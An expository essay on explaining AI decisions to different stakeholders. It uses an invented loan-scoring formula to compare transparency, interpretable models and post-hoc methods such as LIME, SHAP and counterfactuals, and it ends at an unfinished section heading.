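# Explaining AI decisions to people with different expertise, and telling transparency from rationalisation

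## What is being explained, and to whom

Banks, hospitals and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help them decide whether to lend to someone, how to treat an illness, or whether to release a defendant on bail. The people who make these decisions and the people affected by them often want to know the reasons, and explainable AI is the research field that tries to provide them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a significant explanation component. Systems of that generation worked from explicit rules, so a programmer could print out the steps that led to a conclusion. But according to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), developers found these traces hard to interpret, and specialists in the subject did not recognise the reasoning. Later systems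 used machine learning, in which a computer fits a rule to past examples instead of following one that somebody wrote, and they lacked even these readable steps.

Before anyone can give a true answer to "why?", they need to settle what the answer should explain and who is asking.

### A refused loan

A small invented case is enough to fix the vocabulary. A lender scores everyone who applies for a personal loan with the formula

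score = 40 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 0.6 × debt ratio in per cent − 8 × missed payments

and approves the loan at 36 or more. The debt ratio is the share of income that goes on repaying debts. One applicant has an income of 40 thousand, a debt ratio of 35 per cent and one missed payment on her record.

| Item | Her value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | | +40 |
| Income (thousands) | 40 | +0.5 | +20 |
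| Debt ratio (per cent) | 35 | −0.6 | −21 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −8 | −8 |
| Score | | | 31 |

She is five points short, so the lender refuses her. The lender, the applicant and the formula are fictitious, and the weights are not based on repayment records.

The formula is a *model*, a rule that takes facts about a case and returns an output. Income, debt ratio and missed payments are its *input features*, the 31 is the *score*, and the 36 is the *threshold* at which the lender's answer changes from no to yes. The *decision* is what the lender then does, in this case refuse. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the general form, in which a function turns a person's features into one number and a cut-off turns that number into a yes or a no. The function need not come from data. The chapter's example is the body mass index, weight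 divided by height squared, which one could cut off at 30 to flag people at risk of diabetes, though not very accurately.

Real scorecards can look much like the invented one. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, though the text dates from 2007) is a chapter from a US bank regulator's manual for its examiners. It describes application scoring as a sum of points for items such as income, length of employment and time at the current address. Each bank sets its own cut-off according to how much risk it is willing to take.

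A threshold is a different kind of thing from a score. Suppose a lender knew the probability p that an applicant would repay. Approving her carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, where L is what a bad loan costs. Refusing her forgoes an expected profit of p × G, where G is the profit on a good loan. Approval is cheaper when p is greater than L / (L + G). If L and G are equal, the threshold is 0.5, the textbook result for equally costly errors. If a bad loan costs nine times what a good one earns, the threshold is 0.9. An applicant with an 80 per cent chance of repaying would get the loan under the first threshold but not the second, though nothing about her has changed. The invented score is not a probability, but somebody still had to choose its threshold of 36, and that choice also depends on how the lender weighs the two errors.

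So an account of how the 31 came about is not yet an account of the refusal. The ICO's *Definitions*, part of the guidance on explaining AI decisions from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, keeps the two apart. A model's output is a prediction, a recommendation or a classification, and the decision is the action that follows, either automatically or after a human has weighed the output with other information. (The ICO has this guidance under review following a change in the law in 2025.)

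Several steps may come between a model's output and the decision. Martens and colleagues note that a working system can combine several models and usually adds business rules, blacklists and whitelists. According to the FDIC manual, some banks set one cut-off for the application score and another for the credit bureau score, and management has to decide how to handle applicants who pass one and fail the other. If such an applicant is refused, even a perfect explanation of either score would not explain the refusal. Nor would it explain an override, where a member of staff departs from what the score indicates.

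### Operator, decision-maker, affected person

The *operator* is the person who uses the system's output case by case, here the loan officer who types in the figures and reads off 31. Clinicians and caseworkers can also be operators. The *decision-maker* is the person or body accountable for adopting the system or for the decisions people make with it, here the managers who brought in the formula and settled on 36. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about, here the applicant.

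This division is coarser than some. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles, adding the people who build a system, those whose personal data was used to train it and those who audit it. They also use a loan application as an example, and their "executor" is closest to the decision-maker here. Their executors are the senior employees who set the business logic, because the customer-facing officer only passes on the result. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses the same scheme and the same kind of loan system, but his executor is a back-office employee who reads a risk value of 0.794 and decides a single application. Tomsett and colleagues could not fully agree on how the roles apply in medicine, where the doctor acts on the system's advice but the patient makes the final decision on treatment.

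It seems best to treat the roles as positions that people move in and out of. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites an interview study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. For example, a loan officer who has to face a disappointed customer may well want to know the same things as the customer.

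Position still affects what someone can see. Zednik borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. By that standard, the invented formula is opaque to an applicant who has never seen it, but not to an officer who has it pinned above the desk. Training also matters. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI website, says that what a data scientist finds clear may confuse a judge.

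### Four questions in one word

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. But when the applicant asks why the lender turned her down, she may be asking any of four things, and a correct answer to one can be useless or misleading as an answer to another.

She may want to know how the system computed the output. For the invented loan, the complete answer is 40 + 20 − 21 − 8 = 31. Anyone with the formula and her figures can repeat the sum and get the same number.

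Or she may want to know which inputs made the difference. The sum does not settle this, because the answer depends on whom she compares herself with. As the same review stresses, why-questions are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened *rather than* another. Compared with an applicant who has the same income and debts but a clean record, and who scores 39, she was refused because of the missed payment. Compared with one who has the same debt ratio and missed payment but an income of 50, and who scores exactly 36, she was refused because of her income. Both explanations are true. Picking the largest number in the table does not settle the question either. The debt ratio took 21 points off her score and the missed payment only 8, yet removing the missed payment alone would have been enough for approval. Whoever answers her has to choose which inputs to mention, and can choose badly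 or in their own interest.

Third, she may want to know whether the decision is right. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of methods for interpreting machine learning, separates "why" questions from "why-should" questions. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish asking why the system denied me credit from asking why I am not creditworthy. The lender can do the arithmetic correctly and still be wrong in at least two ways. The missed payment may be a clerical error at her old bank, in which case 31 is the correct output for a false input. Or the weights may predict repayment poorly. They are invented, so there is no reason to think they predict it well, and examining the formula would not reveal that.

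Finally, she may be asking who is responsible for the refusal. She needs the name of an office and perhaps a telephone number, neither of which is in the formula. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation. One of them, the "responsibility explanation", covers who develops and manages the system and whom to contact for a human review. The other five cover the rationale of the decision, the data behind it, its fairness, the system's safety and performance, and its impact.

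The ICO's list is useful, but its treatment of the rationale conflates what justifies a decision with what caused it. The ICO says that the primary aim of explaining an AI decision is to justify the particular result to the individual, and that part of the rationale is to show how the technical logic provides evidence for the decision. An applicant may reasonably want a justification, but a lender trying to justify a refusal will look for considerations that support it, and those may not be the ones that produced it. The lender's explanation could then be a rationalisation, an account that someone offers because it is acceptable and not because it tracks the cause.

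Zednik instead divides questions by the role of the person asking. Operators get "what" questions, about which output goes with which input. Decision-makers, auditors and affected people get "why" questions, about whether the system's behaviour matches some regularity in the world, such as a link between low income and default. "How" questions, about the processes that connect input to output, go mostly to the people who build the system. This is a sensible guide to what each person needs in order to do a job, but it is probably too neat to predict what people will ask. The applicant could ask all four of the questions above in a single phone call, and the officer who takes the call will need to notice when she moves from one to the next.

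### From four terms to billions

The invented formula is about as easy to explain as a model can be. It has four terms, and each weight has a meaning that is easy to put in ordinary words and is the same for everyone. A missed payment lowers the score by eight points, whoever missed it. The officer explains the score by showing the applicant the table.

A neural network is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units, with an adjustable number, or parameter, on each connection between them. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of parameters, and reading just the first billion at one a second would take more than thirty years. Zednik points out that developers can normally look up every value, yet are often the first to call for further explanation. A bigger problem than the number of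 parameters is that they interact, so what one contributes depends on the values of others. Many networks also form internal representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto any single parameter. In a network, a missed payment might count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, depending on everything else in their files, so it would have no fixed score such as "minus eight".

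In 2018, Preece and colleagues saw no prospect of a readable trace at the level of individual artificial neurons. Instead, people commonly receive an explanation that a second procedure produces after the output, and that explanation can be wrong about the model.

Suppose the officer tells the applicant that the lender refused her because she has not been in her job long enough. This is false, because the formula has no term for employment. But she can understand it without any training, and it may well satisfy her, since it fits what most people believe about lending and real scorecards do award points for length of employment. Martens and colleagues give nearly the same example, an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it, and they warn that a convincing explanation can leave people believing they understand a model's logic when they do not. With the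 invented formula, the officer or the applicant could find the error by checking the four terms. If the lender used a neural network with billions of parameters, the same explanation would be just as clear and satisfying, but neither of them would have a short list of terms to check it against.

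## What transparency means

The lender in the invented case could print its formula on every refusal letter, so that the applicant could redo the sum herself. Transparency in this sense is access to the procedure that produces the decision, in a form that someone can follow. A post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision, does not give the reader this access.

Researchers don't fully agree on what counts as following a procedure, and a model can pass one reasonable test of it while failing another.

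### Three ways to follow a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if someone can explain in words what each input, parameter and calculation means. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure, and means that someone understands how it arrives at a model and can say, for example, whether it will always arrive at the same one.

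The loan formula passes the first test because it has only four terms, so the officer can do the sum on paper. It also passes the second, because each weight has a plain meaning. But Lipton warns that such meanings are fragile. A model may link flu vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age or infancy. If a lender fitted the loan weights to real repayment records and then added the number of overdrafts as a fourth input, the −8 for a missed payment might shrink to −3, even though no borrower had behaved differently.

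The third test doesn't apply because nobody trained the formula and its weights are made up. A real lender might use logistic regression, a standard way of fitting weights to past cases. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses it and gives interpretability as a reason. For linear models like this, the fitting provably converges on a single set of weights.

A decision tree gives a more mixed result. It is a series of yes-or-no questions, each leading to another question or to a decision. If every path through a tree has eleven questions, the tree has 4,095 nodes, of which 2,047 are questions and 2,048 are end points. The officer can take one applicant through it in a minute or so, and each question makes sense by itself. But nobody could keep all 2,048 end points in mind, or notice that two similar applicants get different answers in distant branches. Lipton therefore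 suggests that simulatability may come in two forms, one depending on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single case. An applicant checking her own refusal probably needs only her path, while the managers responsible for all the decisions need the whole tree. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, limited their trees to a depth of six, which allows at most 64 end points, because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

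A large neural network fails all three tests. Its billions of interacting parameters rule out the first two. On the third, Lipton notes that nobody fully understands why modern training methods work or can guarantee that they will work on a new problem. But transparency depends on a model's size as well as its type. A network with the loan's three inputs and two hidden units has eleven parameters, and the officer could work through it with a calculator. Lipton concludes that deep trees, unwieldy rule lists and linear models with many inputs can be less transparent than a compact network.

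The tiny network also shows that a model can have one of these properties without another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This seems wrong, because the officer could calculate the network's output without being able to say what either hidden unit stands for. She could also calculate the result of a short formula without knowing what its inputs mean, if a supplier had renamed them V1, V2 and V3.

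### What publishing the code would cure

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity in a system. A company or state may keep the procedure secret. The people who see it may lack the technical training to read it. Or the procedure may work at a scale, and in a way, that does not match human reasoning, so even a trained reader cannot follow it.

Publishing the code ends the secrecy, but people may still not understand it. If the lender publishes its formula as a computer program, a programmer can follow it at once, but the applicant may need a table in plain words or an adviser who can read the program for her. If the lender publishes a large neural network, both the applicant and the programmer get a file of several billion numbers. An outside expert could then run the network on test cases she chooses. This would be valuable, but she would be experimenting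 on the model, as she might on a drug, rather than reading it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes two kinds of black box: functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions their owners keep private. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, prefer a continuous spectrum, on which a system's place depends partly on what its audience already knows. Their spectrum therefore accounts for lack of training, which Burrell lists but Rudin leaves out.

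COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it from questionnaires, without any standard machine-learning method, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the owner published it. Disclosure would therefore do much more to make COMPAS understandable than it would for a deep network.

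Owners who refuse to disclose often argue that people would game a published score. Rudin replies that a score open to gaming was probably badly designed, since people should have to become better borrowers to improve a good credit score. This is a fair standard, but real scores do not always meet it. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio for a credit score by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. The invented formula can be gamed in a similar way. If the applicant lowered her ratio from 35 to 26 per cent by spreading her existing repayments over more years, she would score 36.4 and get the loan. She would still owe at least as much as before, and it is debatable whether she would be a safer borrower.

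### MYCIN, or a true account that leaves out the reasons

MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections such as meningitis, using rules that it could print in English. Scott, Clancey and colleagues write in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that its designers thought people would accept such a program more readily if it could explain its actions.

Whenever MYCIN prompted the doctor for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that required it. In one consultation, the question was whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The first WHY displayed a rule connecting this with a suppressed immune system, and the second displayed a rule connecting a suppressed immune system with steroid treatment. The third displayed the rule behind the whole line of questioning: if a patient has bacterial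 meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is taking steroids, then there is evidence for E. coli with a strength of 0.4, and weaker evidence for other bacteria.

The display was faithful because it showed the rules the program was using. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, found out why specialists had not recognised their own reasoning in such traces when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. The program could display a rule but had no information about why the rule was sound, as he explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article.

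His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule includes only the child's age and the prohibition. The omission matters in unusual cases. If a child is gravely ill and the alternatives are poor, a doctor deciding whether to break the rule needs to know that it is there to prevent stained teeth rather than death.

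Clancey also found that MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, so it might have asked about alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had typed one rule in before the other. The numbers attached to causal rules generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how serious it would be to miss it, so a doctor who read 0.4 as a probability would have misread it. Some parts of the rules did not mean what they appeared to mean, even though the rules seem to do very well on Lipton's second test because each one is a readable sentence.

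The reasons why a MYCIN rule is right are a justification, and they belong beside the program's trace under a separate label. Clancey observes that doctors often could not say why rules they believed and followed were correct, and that experts mostly do not think through the intermediate steps when they treat ordinary patients. MYCIN did not go through those steps either. If it had presented the explanation about bones and teeth as its own reasoning, it would have misled the doctor about how it reached its conclusion, even though the explanation is true of tetracycline.

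A justification can also be wrong and still help people remember a rule. Medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited this account, but the diagnostic sign remained useful. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey no longer regarded the justifications as objective proof of a rule. He called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help a later reader understand why somebody wrote the rule and how to improve it.

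The loan officer has the same limitation as MYCIN. If the applicant asks why a missed payment lowers the score by eight points rather than three, the officer can only point to the table again.

### An open model in a closed process

Transparency of the model covers the calculation that turns 35, 40 and 1 into a score of 31. Much of what the applicant might want to see lies outside the model and requires transparency of the process. That includes how the lender got those figures, such as who entered her missed payment, and who chose the weights and the threshold and on what evidence. It also includes the lender's policy, written or not, on when staff may override a score, and what people did with the result.

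Even if COMPAS works as designed, people can enter the wrong data. According to Rudin, it draws on more than 130 factors, and typing errors seem to be common. If each entry independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. For the three inputs of the loan formula, it is about 3 per cent. Publishing the COMPAS formula would make a form easier to check, but a defendant who had never seen her own answers still couldn't find a mistake in them.

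How judges use the score can be equally obscure. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. With an open model, judges could see what was missing, but a defendant still could not see how her judge had weighed the score against the crime.

A hospital could document where a neural network's training data came from, who tested the network, on which patients and with what results, even if nobody could understand how the network calculates its results. That record may be more useful than the network's parameters to a manager deciding whether to adopt the system, but it would not let a patient check the calculation in her own case.

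### The argument for models that need no explaining

Rudin thinks that in high-stakes decisions the attempt to explain black boxes is a mistake from the start. Her alternative is to use interpretable models, which are models that their designers have constrained so that people can make sense of them. Her argument has roughly these steps, of which she leaves the third mostly implicit:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates the first.
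2. The imitation must be wrong about the black box in some cases, and the reader cannot tell which.
3. When a decision can do someone serious harm, an explanation that may be wrong is not good enough.
4. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, and this is exactly what the model computes.
5. For high-stakes problems, developers can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the best black box.

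So people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models and not explained black boxes.

Rudin argues that if a model built to imitate a black box matched it perfectly, the imitation could replace it. If the imitation agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about the black box one time in ten. Even when their outputs agree, the two models may rely on different information. In data where race is correlated with age and criminal record, a model that relies on race could closely match one that relies only on age and criminal record.

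Step 1 does not cover every kind of explanation. If the officer tells the applicant that she would have scored 39 without the missed payment, this counterfactual explanation reports what the formula itself would have done, rather than imitating it. It would be just as exact if the formula were a neural network and the officer ran it again without the missed payment. Rudin separately objects that counterfactuals do not help anyone combine the score with facts outside the database. That objection seems right for a judge who has to weigh the seriousness of a crime, but less of a problem for an applicant who wants to know what affected her score.

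Rudin also allows that imperfect explanations have some use. One team found that its neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment, not the patient's body. She says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. A developer looking for faults can use explanations that are wrong one time in ten because she can check each lead, which the applicant usually cannot do.

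Step 4 is true almost by definition, but an exact explanation can still be unreadable, as with the tree of 4,095 nodes, which is its own explanation. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models have this problem. These models, which researchers routinely call "glass-box", give each input its own curve and add up the results, sometimes with a further surface for each pair of inputs. Koike says the fitted curves are often so jagged, and the plots so many, that nobody can compare them with what experts in the field know. He has a reason to stress the problem because he is proposing a simpler alternative, but Lipton's tests lead to the same conclusion. As an interpretable model is made more flexible to improve its accuracy, the case for step 4 weakens.

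### How much accuracy is lost

Most of the dispute is over step 5. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as a spreadsheet with named columns. Her main example is a three-rule model that the machine-learning algorithm CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS on the same data.

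This is a strong case against paying for COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about complex models, because COMPAS is a secret questionnaire and not the best that machine learning can do. Rudin adds, however, that standard machine-learning methods have not predicted reoffending noticeably better than interpretable ones.

Larger comparisons on tabular data are less favourable to the simplest models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a method rated 400 points higher than another should win about 91 per cent of comparisons, and the scale is set so that an untuned random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scores 1,000. In the 2025 ranking, the best neural network scored 1,569 and the best set of boosted trees 1,532, while linear models scored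 919 even after tuning. The 613-point gap between the boosted trees and the linear models implies that the trees should win about 97 per cent of comparisons.

The leading methods have since moved further ahead. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a rating of 1,957 for Kumo-Tabular, a large network trained in advance for use on many different tables. Ratings depend on which methods are being compared, so the figures from the two years are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the opaque methods have stopped improving.

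Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a method that always loses narrowly would have a very low rating. *XNNTab* (2025) gives actual scores on seven tabular datasets, using macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect model. XGBoost is a form of boosted trees. XNNTab, the paper's own proposal, is a neural network that the paper classes as fully interpretable.

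| Dataset label | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| AD | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| SB | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| CH | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| GE | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| CO | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| CA | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

Choosing logistic regression lowers the score by 0.015 on CR but halves it on CO. A decision tree recovers most of the loss on CO, and in every row the best interpretable model scores at most 0.064 below XGBoost. But that model is usually XNNTab, and a loan officer probably could not step through its network as she can step through four terms. How much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model therefore depends on the data and on how strictly "interpretable" is defined.

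Koike's results show that a model can lose accuracy by treating inputs one at a time when they act jointly. On records of bicycle hire, a linear model has a typical error of 142, an additive model with one curve per input has 100, and the same kind of model with pairs of inputs has 49. On a dataset of health indicators for diabetes, the linear model ranks people almost as well as the additive model with pairs, with scores of 0.825 and 0.831 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

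Other recent evidence is more favourable to Rudin. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque combinations of models were only modestly more accurate. It also describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off, which supports her on accuracy. But the same study found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, which counts against her reason for wanting them. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, the kind a lender makes, they found no stable ranking, so a developer who wants a good interpretable model has to try several.

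Rudin would object that benchmarks use fixed datasets, whereas in practice analysts look at the results, find faults in the data and try again. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from correcting the data after reading the models. A readable model plausibly makes such faults easier to find. But this evidence comes from one project, described by a participant, and analysts can clean data for a black box too.

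The case is harder for images and text. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that deep networks generally perform best where data is plentiful. For example, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues found that a linear model misread 12 per cent of handwritten digits, while their neural network misread just under 1 per cent. The linear model was not very transparent either, because its inputs were individual pixels, which mean nothing on their own. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can still build some interpretability into a network without losing accuracy, for example by having it reason from known cases. Parts of the network would then have a meaning, but presumably nobody could work through the whole network step by step.

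Rudin admits that good interpretable models also take expert time and hard computation to build. Common shortcuts may produce a model with 200 conditions where one with five would be equally accurate, and CORELS needed specialised mathematics to find its three rules in under a minute. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. Rudin answers that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model, which is surely right for a bank or a court system.

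She draws two possible rules from this. Under the stronger one, nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule so that the deployer must prove no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Under the weaker rule, an organisation that introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

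The evidence fits the weaker rule better, since the loss ranges from nothing to more than half the score and nobody can know it in advance. A lender's data resembles the tabular data on which the loss is often small, but the lender would have to measure it. Even a small loss can matter. If the lender decides 10,000 applications a year, one percentage point of accuracy is 100 decisions, and its managers would have to judge whether getting those 100 right matters more than letting every refused applicant check the calculation behind her refusal.

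## Explanations produced after the decision, and whether they are faithful

If the lender's managers choose a black box, the officer can no longer show a refused applicant the calculation, but the lender can give the applicant a post-hoc explanation. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are among the best-known methods for producing one. In their general form, they feed the model altered inputs and record the outputs, so they need no access to its inner workings. The loan formula is a good test case for them because anyone can check the results against its four terms.

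### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case, and LIME tries to describe that local behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case. With a text, LIME deletes some of the words, and with a picture it greys out patches.
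2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. Its weights are the explanation.

In symbols, x is the case, f is the model and z is an altered copy. LIME looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

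The squared term measures how far g's output is from the model's on each copy. The weight π(z) depends on the distance D and on σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by capping how many inputs g may use.

Suppose an analyst makes five copies of the applicant with incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand and changes nothing else. The formula scores them 21, 26, 31, 36 and 41. For any σ, the best-fitting line rises by 0.5 points per thousand, which is the true weight.

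But a black box may return only refusals and approvals, coded as 0 and 1. The five outputs are then 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which no straight line fits exactly. The best-fitting line rises by about 0.046 per thousand with σ at 10 thousand, and by about 0.034 with σ at 20 thousand. If the analyst restricts the copies to incomes between 32 and 48 thousand, the lender refuses all of them, so the line is flat and income appears not to matter. None of these results is a mistake, but an applicant who hears only the result cannot know which neighbourhood it describes.

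Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly irregular even close to the case, there may be no simple model that is faithful to it. They propose measuring how well g fits the altered copies and reporting this with the explanation. They also describe LIME as fairly robust to the randomness of the sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook.

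### SHAP: sharing out the difference

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of a method for explaining models, which they called SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for a reference case. The method starts from the reference, switches one input at a time to the applicant's value and notes how far the output moves. The movement can depend on which inputs have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order. The contribution of input i is

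φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Strictly, f(S) is the model's average output over people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. For a linear formula with independent inputs, using a single average applicant instead gives the same answer.

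Take an average applicant with an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and 0.5 missed payments, who would score 43. Switching to the refused applicant's income lowers this to 38, switching to her debt ratio lowers it to 35, and switching to her missed payment lowers it to 31. In reverse order, the scores are 39, 36 and 31. Either way, income contributes −5, the debt ratio −3 and the missed payment −4. All six orders agree because the formula simply adds its terms, and each contribution is the weight times the applicant's distance from the average. (Lundberg and Lee print the starting value for linear models as the formula's constant, here 40, but the contributions only add up to 31 if they start from 43.)

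The order does matter if the analyst explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the score. The average applicant gets the loan. She would still get it, with a score of exactly 36, if she had the refused applicant's debt ratio and missed payment but kept her average income. She would be refused if she had the refused applicant's lower income and either of the other two changes. So income turns approval into refusal in four of the six orders, and the debt ratio and the missed payment do so in one each. Income therefore accounts for 67 per cent of the decision, compared with 42 per cent of the gap in the score.

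Lundberg and Lee base their case for SHAP on three properties. Local accuracy means the contributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means an absent input gets a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input has at least as much effect as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall. They show that only Shapley values satisfy all three, and that LIME's usual settings do not. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reformulates their definitions and gives formal proofs of their two theorems.

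This uniqueness is an advantage over methods based on rules of thumb, but it holds only once somebody has decided what an absent input means, which the theorem doesn't specify. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that it is unclear how to choose this baseline and that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Three inputs have 8 subsets and twenty have 1,048,576, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

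### Counterfactuals: searching for the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal one as altering the facts as little as possible. For a rejected applicant with case x, a search program therefore looks for the case x′ that the model would approve and that has the smallest distance d(x, x′) from x.

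The refused applicant would get the loan with an income of 50 thousand, with a debt ratio of 26.6 per cent, or with no missed payments. Which of these is nearest depends on how the program compares a thousand of income, a percentage point of debt ratio and one missed payment. On the raw numbers, having no missed payments is nearest, because that input changes by 1, while the debt ratio changes by 8.4 and income by 10. The program could instead divide each change by how much that input typically varies. If incomes typically vary by 20 thousand, debt ratios by 10 points and missed payments by 0.5, the distances are 0.5 for income, 0.84 for the debt ratio and 2 for missed payments, so income is nearest.

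*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls defining distance a key challenge, because the numerical scales of different inputs do not correspond in any meaningful way. The 2017 paper accepts that the right distance varies from case to case, and suggests that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the nearest one alone. These counterfactuals could include combinations, such as 4 thousand more income with a debt ratio of 30 per cent, which also scores exactly 36.

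A counterfactual explanation can be accurate but incomplete. An applicant who is told only that a higher income would have been enough does not learn that her debts or missed payment also mattered.

### How the main reason changes

Another sensible reference for SHAP, besides the average applicant, is someone the lender narrowly approved. This person has an income of 42, a debt ratio of 25, one missed payment and a score of 38.

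| Input | Her value | Average applicant | Contribution | Narrowly approved applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −5 | 42 | −1 |
| Debt ratio (per cent) | 35 | 30 | −3 | 25 | −6 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 31 | 43 | −12 | 38 | −7 |

Income is the main reason for her refusal when she is compared with the average applicant, but the debt ratio is the main reason when she is compared with the narrowly approved one. The missed payment ranks second in the first comparison and contributes nothing in the second. Everyone involved can read the whole formula, so the difference does not come from opacity. Both columns are correct, but an attribution is incomplete without a stated reference.

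### Faithful or merely convincing

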